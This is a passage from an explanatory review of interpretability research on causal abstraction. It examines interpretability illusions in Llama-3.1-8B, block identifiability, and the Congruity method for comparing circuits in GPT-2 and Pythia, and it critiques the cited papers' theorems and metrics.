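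The addition task is more worrying than the one about gender and verb number because its algorithm is plausible. A model adding 27 and 64 might add the ones digits, notice that the total is more than 9, and carry a one to the tens. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets more than 99% of such sums right. Directions found with the slightly more flexible map made the swaps work, including on new sums.

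To check whether the model used these directions to carry, Sutter and colleagues first trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. For every whole number from 1 to 9, at least 96.6% of the swaps succeeded. The carry could seemingly make the model add 3 or subtract 7, which has nothing to do with carrying. Getting the model to add or subtract 10 is therefore weak evidence that it uses these directions to carry.

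They also removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs the plane to add, but the test isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

Finally, they moved inputs to many points in the plane and mapped how the answer changed. In the gender example, we can describe each subject by the first activation and the second minus the first. A man is at (−1, 0) and a woman at (1, −2). Swapping only the first coordinate moves the man to (1, 0), where no subject normally is, and this makes the verb plural. Swapping both moves him to the woman's position, and the verb stays singular. If gender really controlled the verb, this second swap would have changed it. The maps for gender and for carrying had this pattern. The map for whether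 the subject is singular or plural, which really does control the verb, did not. Singular and plural subjects were each in the region that produced the right verb.

A further experiment shows that a false abstraction can pass a test on new inputs. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the answer, so that entertainment meant positive and food meant negative. They then tested the map on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data. Swapping in the topic made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one, even though the adjectives should have determined the answer.

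Earlier researchers described similar "interpretability illusions", in which a swap uses a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Others replied that this isn't always a fault, because a direction that carries real information in one layer may partly overlap with one that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues answer that linking two unrelated directions is the fault, whether or not the network uses either of them for something else.

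But they define "unrelated" only informally. Gender and the number of a verb are clearly separate in English, but carrying and the tens digit are not, so the case against the carry feature depends on the three checks. The first check is particularly useful because it needs no theory of what counts as unrelated. If a map can make a nonsensical algorithm succeed as easily as a sensible one, the sensible one's success shows little. Failing these checks doesn't prove that a model lacks the variable, since the model could store it in another form.

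### Keeping an abstraction when the coordinates change

In all these cases, the part of the activations to swap is found by searching for a high score. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start instead from activations already divided into blocks, each standing for one variable of the simpler model. They ask which changes of coordinates would preserve this correspondence.

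Two networks trained on the same data may store the same information differently. For some types of network, researchers have proved block identifiability, which means that training recovers the same blocks each time, although the order of the blocks and the coordinates inside each one can vary. Suppose one network has a block containing LDL and HDL, and another has a block containing their sum and difference. We can calculate total cholesterol from either block, and setting the whole block in either network sets the total there.

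Zaghw and colleagues prove that every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks survives any reversible change within the blocks, followed by any reordering of coordinates that have the same possible values, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

Mixing two blocks shows what goes wrong. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be separate blocks with values of 0 or 1, and replace them with

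$$
y_1 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2
$$

No information is lost, since $x_1 = y_1 \text{ XOR } y_2$. But calculating $x_1$ now requires both new variables, and setting $x_1$ to 0 means setting $y_1$ to the value of $y_2$. The two models still agree if we translate interventions this way, but $x_1$ no longer has its own block that we can set to a fixed value.

Mixing can happen to preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose four such variables form two blocks, and the simpler model contains only $x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2$ and $x_3 \text{ XOR } x_4$. If we replace $x_1$ with $x_1 \text{ XOR } x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_2 \text{ XOR } x_3$, the two copies of $x_3$ cancel, so the simpler model doesn't change.

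Zaghw and colleagues ran a small experiment in moving interventions between autoencoders, which are networks that compress each observation into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They generated artificial data from two pairs of numbers. In each pair, one number was a concept to change and the other was a detail to leave alone. Each autoencoder had two blocks of two coordinates. The researchers found the edit that changed a concept in a reference network, translated it into the coordinates of other networks, and compared each result with the observation that the change should have produced.

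The translated edits worked well. Their error was between 0.009 and 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.007 for the same edits in the reference network and about 0.008 when the other networks simply reconstructed an observation. But the researchers included only four of the ten other networks, because the rest didn't reconstruct the data well enough. The networks also had the same structure as the process that generated the data, and the researchers used the true values of the concepts to identify each block. The experiment shows that the transfer can work under these favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that it would work in a language model.

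The theorem still bears on the dispute over linear maps. A change of coordinates within a block doesn't affect the result, however non-linear it is, because swapping the whole block replaces the same activations in any coordinates. Mixing blocks can distort the result even when the map is linear. In the gender example, if gender and verb number were fixed as separate blocks, swapping only the gender block would take the man from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), and the verb would stay singular. The parasite feature depends on a coordinate that combines gender and verb number.

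Fixing the blocks in advance would therefore prevent the map from acting as a lookup table, but only if the blocks were chosen by some criterion other than high IIA. If they were found with DAS, they could include a parasite feature, and the theorem would guarantee that it was preserved too. Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks and the abstraction as given, and list finding them as one of the main open problems.

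## GPT-2 and Pythia: comparing two networks without interpreting either

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers first have to propose one. For many tasks, such as continuing any piece of English text, nobody knows what to propose. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask only whether two networks follow the same algorithm, whatever it is. Jantzen asked the same question about the growth laws of two species of bacteria. A reliable test would let researchers study a small network and apply what they learn to a large one that works the same way.

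### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva call an algorithm an interpretation of a network if it is a causal abstraction of the network's circuit. The network is then an implementation of that interpretation. One interpretation has many implementations, and Méloux and colleagues showed that one network can have several interpretations. Sun and Toneva therefore call two interpretations equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

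For example, the small XOR network implements the algorithm that computes OR and AND, because every swap succeeded. Under the same alignment, the network doesn't implement the algorithm that checks whether only $a$ is 1 and whether only $b$ is 1, because many of those swaps failed. The two algorithms are therefore not equivalent, although they always give the same answer.

This works only if we fix the level of detail and limit the permitted translations. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise any two networks with the same outputs would share an interpretation, because we could describe both as a single step from input to output. And if each network has a part that doesn't affect its output, a reversible translation could store the rest of the first network's state in the second network's unused part, and vice versa. The translation would relate the two networks perfectly without revealing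 anything about how either one works, much like the lookup tables in the previous case.

### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva use a sample. Their algorithm, Congruity, has four steps:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Each variant should keep the original's interpretation.
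2. Pick two variants of each network, run them on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Check whether a variant of the first network is closer to the other variant of the first network than to a variant of the second. Then do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat this many times. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of rounds in which the first and second networks' variants were closer to their own kind.

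The score is

$$
\text{Congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|
$$

If the variants are impossible to tell apart, both shares are about 50% and the score is 1. If the variants are always closer to their own kind, both shares are 100% and the score is 0. Shares of 95% and 92% give a score of 0.13.

The formula is flawed because it also gives a score of 1 when $p_1$ is 100% and $p_2$ is 0%. Suppose the first network's variants are nearly identical, while the second network's each differ from them by the same amount, in directions perpendicular to one another. The second network's variants are then about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the first network's. Every variant is closest to the first network's variants, so the score is 1 even though the two sets are easy to distinguish. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal this.

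The distance between two variants depends on how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's:

$$
d_{\text{repr}} = \max\left(\min_A \lVert AH_1 - H_2\rVert,\ \min_B \lVert H_1 - BH_2\rVert\right)
$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the activations from all the layers, and the maps $A$ and $B$ cannot increase the length of any vector. Taking the larger of the two errors means the match has to work in both directions.

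A linear map can miss a match between two networks that store the same information in different ways. Sun and Toneva reply that researchers could apply a non-linear function to the activations before comparing them, but they would have to limit the function's flexibility, as with alignment maps.

### Six ways to check a permutation

The first experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. Each network took ten numbers from 1 to 10 and output whether they were all different. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions by hand. Four start by sorting the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. A repeated number breaks the alternation because sorting puts its copies next to each other. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count repeats. For example, 3, 1, 2 becomes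 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, and 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which repeats 1.

They wrote the solutions in RASP, a programming language that can be compiled into transformers. For each solution, they then trained 100 new networks to respond to interchange interventions the same way as the compiled transformer. These networks had two to six layers, and the widest had 64 times as many activations per position as the narrowest. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

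Sets of networks with the same solution had high Congruity scores. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting solutions, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The 0.43 appears to include each sorting solution's comparison with itself. If those four comparisons scored close to 1, different sorting solutions averaged about 0.24, which is still much higher than 0.01. So the score seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

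This is the best evidence for Congruity, because the networks varied widely in size and the researchers knew the right answers. But it doesn't test the algorithm's first step as researchers would use it on an unfamiliar network. The researchers made the variants by training networks to follow a known solution rather than by altering the unimportant parts of a finished network.

### Predicting names

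The second experiment used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was again to predict the right name, such as "Matthew" after "Matthew and Robert went to the park, and Robert gave a ring to".

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes how GPT-2 does this using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Others use this to stop a third group, the mover heads, from attending to "Robert". The mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Matthew". Researchers first found this circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model, and Merullo and colleagues found it again, with minor differences, in the next size up, GPT-2 Medium.

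Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside its circuit with the outputs the same heads gave when the two names were swapped. They compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

They take this as a success because they understand earlier work to have found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. But that work only weakly supports a sharp division between them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues checked whether the Pythia circuit was similar to those in earlier models. They found mover heads there too, and the algorithm stayed much the same across model sizes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists heads in Pythia-160M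 that stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name, as similar heads do in GPT-2.

The clearest difference that Tigges and colleagues report is that some heads in the original GPT-2 circuit hurt performance by making the right name less likely to be the answer, while the corresponding heads in Pythia help by making the wrong name less likely. But Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium also has a head that makes the wrong name less likely, and it was the most important head in their analysis. In this respect, GPT-2 Medium resembles Pythia more than it resembles the smaller GPT-2.

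This might help explain a result that puzzled Sun and Toneva. Pythia-160M scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 Medium, and so did Pythia-410M with the smallest GPT-2. Sun and Toneva suggest that the models' mover heads may have something in common. A shared way of suppressing the wrong name could explain the score for Pythia-160M, but not the one for Pythia-410M.

The scores within each family could also reflect shared training data and general design, which could make the models' activations similar whatever algorithm they use to predict names. To rule this out, researchers could look for a task on which two models from the same family use different algorithms, or models from different families use the same one.

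### Finding the parts that don't matter

Congruity doesn't require an interpretation, but researchers still have to find out which parts of each network matter. For name prediction, Sun and Toneva could draw on published circuits. They point out that the method needs only a list of parts that can change without affecting the behaviour, not the smallest possible circuit, which is very hard to find. Researchers can quickly estimate how much each part matters.

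Testing parts one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. If two heads can each do the same job, altering either one alone makes no difference, so both look unimportant. Altering both at once could still change how the network gets its answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues found two nearly separate circuits for this task in GPT-2, which raises a similar problem, because the parts "outside the circuit" depend on which circuit someone finds first.

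The choice of alterations also determines what "the same interpretation" means. If we barely change a network, its variants will be almost identical, and it will look different from every other network. If we change it a lot, the variants may no longer share an interpretation. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the alterations set the level of detail at which Congruity compares two networks, and write that researchers have studied them surprisingly little.

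### Predicting the next word

The third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. One was to name a word's part of speech after seeing a few examples, such as "tree: noun" and "run: verb". The other was to predict the next word or punctuation mark in 100 sentences from the web. Sun and Toneva expected the two tasks to be most alike when the prediction depends on grammar rather than meaning.

| What GPT-2 had to predict | Congruity with naming parts of speech |
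|---|---|
| Anything | 0.48 |
| Articles or prepositions | Not significantly different from 0.48 |
| Punctuation that ends a sentence | Higher, by a medium-sized margin |
| Closing brackets or quotation marks | Higher, by a medium-sized margin |
| Punctuation in general | Significant, but a small effect |
| Opening brackets or quotation marks | Significant, but a small effect |

The "small" effects were less than 0.3 standard deviations. Sun and Toneva explain the pattern by arguing that ending a sentence requires knowing whether its grammar is complete, while a writer may add a comma for emphasis. But they chose the groups by intuition, and someone could just as easily have expected articles to depend on grammar.

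The baseline of 0.48 is also hard to interpret. It is much higher than the score of 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models doing the same task, perhaps because the baseline compares two sets of activations from a single network. The same score may therefore mean different things in different experiments.

Merullo and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model predicted a name, and in the other it gave the colour of one of several objects in a list. Of the 32 heads most important to either task, 25 were important to both. On the colour task, the heads that should have suppressed the wrong answers sent a noisy signal. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does for names, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as the name circuit predicted. This approach requires understanding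 at least one of the circuits, a requirement Congruity is meant to avoid.

### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva also prove theorems that relate similar activations to equivalent interpretations. They measure the distance between two interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, by finding the implementation of either one that is furthest from any implementation of the other. The first theorem gives an upper limit:

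$$
d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta
$$

Each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs. Each $\delta$ bounds the error of a linear map from any layer's activations to the output, or from the output back to the activations. The error $\omega$ is small if the activations reveal the parts of the circuit that the distance measures. The theorem also assumes that some network with the first network's architecture implements the second interpretation, and that its activations meet the same $\delta$ condition as the first network's.

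The limit is informative only when the other terms are small. If an interpretation has very different implementations, its $\kappa$ is large, and even a perfect match between the two networks' activations doesn't show that their interpretations are close.

The second theorem is supposed to show the reverse, that very different activations imply different interpretations:

$$
d_{\text{interp}} \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}
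$$

Here $L$ limits how much a change in the circuit can change the activations. But the right-hand side can never be positive. By assumption, one linear map turns the first network's activations into its output, which is close to the second network's output, and another turns the second network's output into its activations. Applying both maps in turn gives an error of at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$, so $d_{\text{repr}}$ can't exceed this amount. Sun and Toneva prove this limit as a step towards the theorem. The theorem therefore implies only that the distance is at least some number that is zero or negative, which is true of any distance.

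The problem comes from assuming that we can recover a network's activations from its output. A network that sorts ten numbers stores information about the sorted list that nobody can work out from a final "yes" or "no". For such a network, $\delta$ must be large, and we can't conclude much from the first theorem either. If $\delta$ is small, the activations contain little information beyond the output, so we can't learn much from them about which algorithm produced that output.

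The third theorem concerns Congruity. It gives a lower limit on how often a variant is closer to variants of its own network than to variants of the other. The limit depends on how often variants of the same network are unusually far apart and how often variants of different networks are unusually close. A margin determines what counts as unusual, and the theorem as printed allows any positive margin. With a large enough margin, no distance is unusual, so the theorem implies that variants are always closer to variants of their own network, even when the two networks are identical. This contradicts Sun and Toneva's calculation that, for identical networks, this happens 50% of the time.

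The argument works if the two interpretations are further apart than the implementations of the first are from one another, and the margin is at most half the difference between these distances. Under that condition, Congruity should be low for clearly different interpretations, as it was for sorting and counting. The theorem doesn't prove that two interpretations with a high Congruity score are the same.
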